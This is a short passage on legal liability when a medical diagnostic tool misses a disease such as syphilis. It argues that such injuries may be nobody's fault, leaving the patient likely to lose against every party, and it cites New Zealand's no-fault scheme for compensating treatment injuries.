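Some injuries will also be nobody's fault. Syphilis might not have been on the tool's list, and a careful nurse might have made the same diagnosis. The doctor might have read every chart she was supposed to, without the patient's being among them. The patient would then probably lose against all four parties. New Zealand has a public scheme that compensates people for many treatment injuries, whether or not anyone was negligent.
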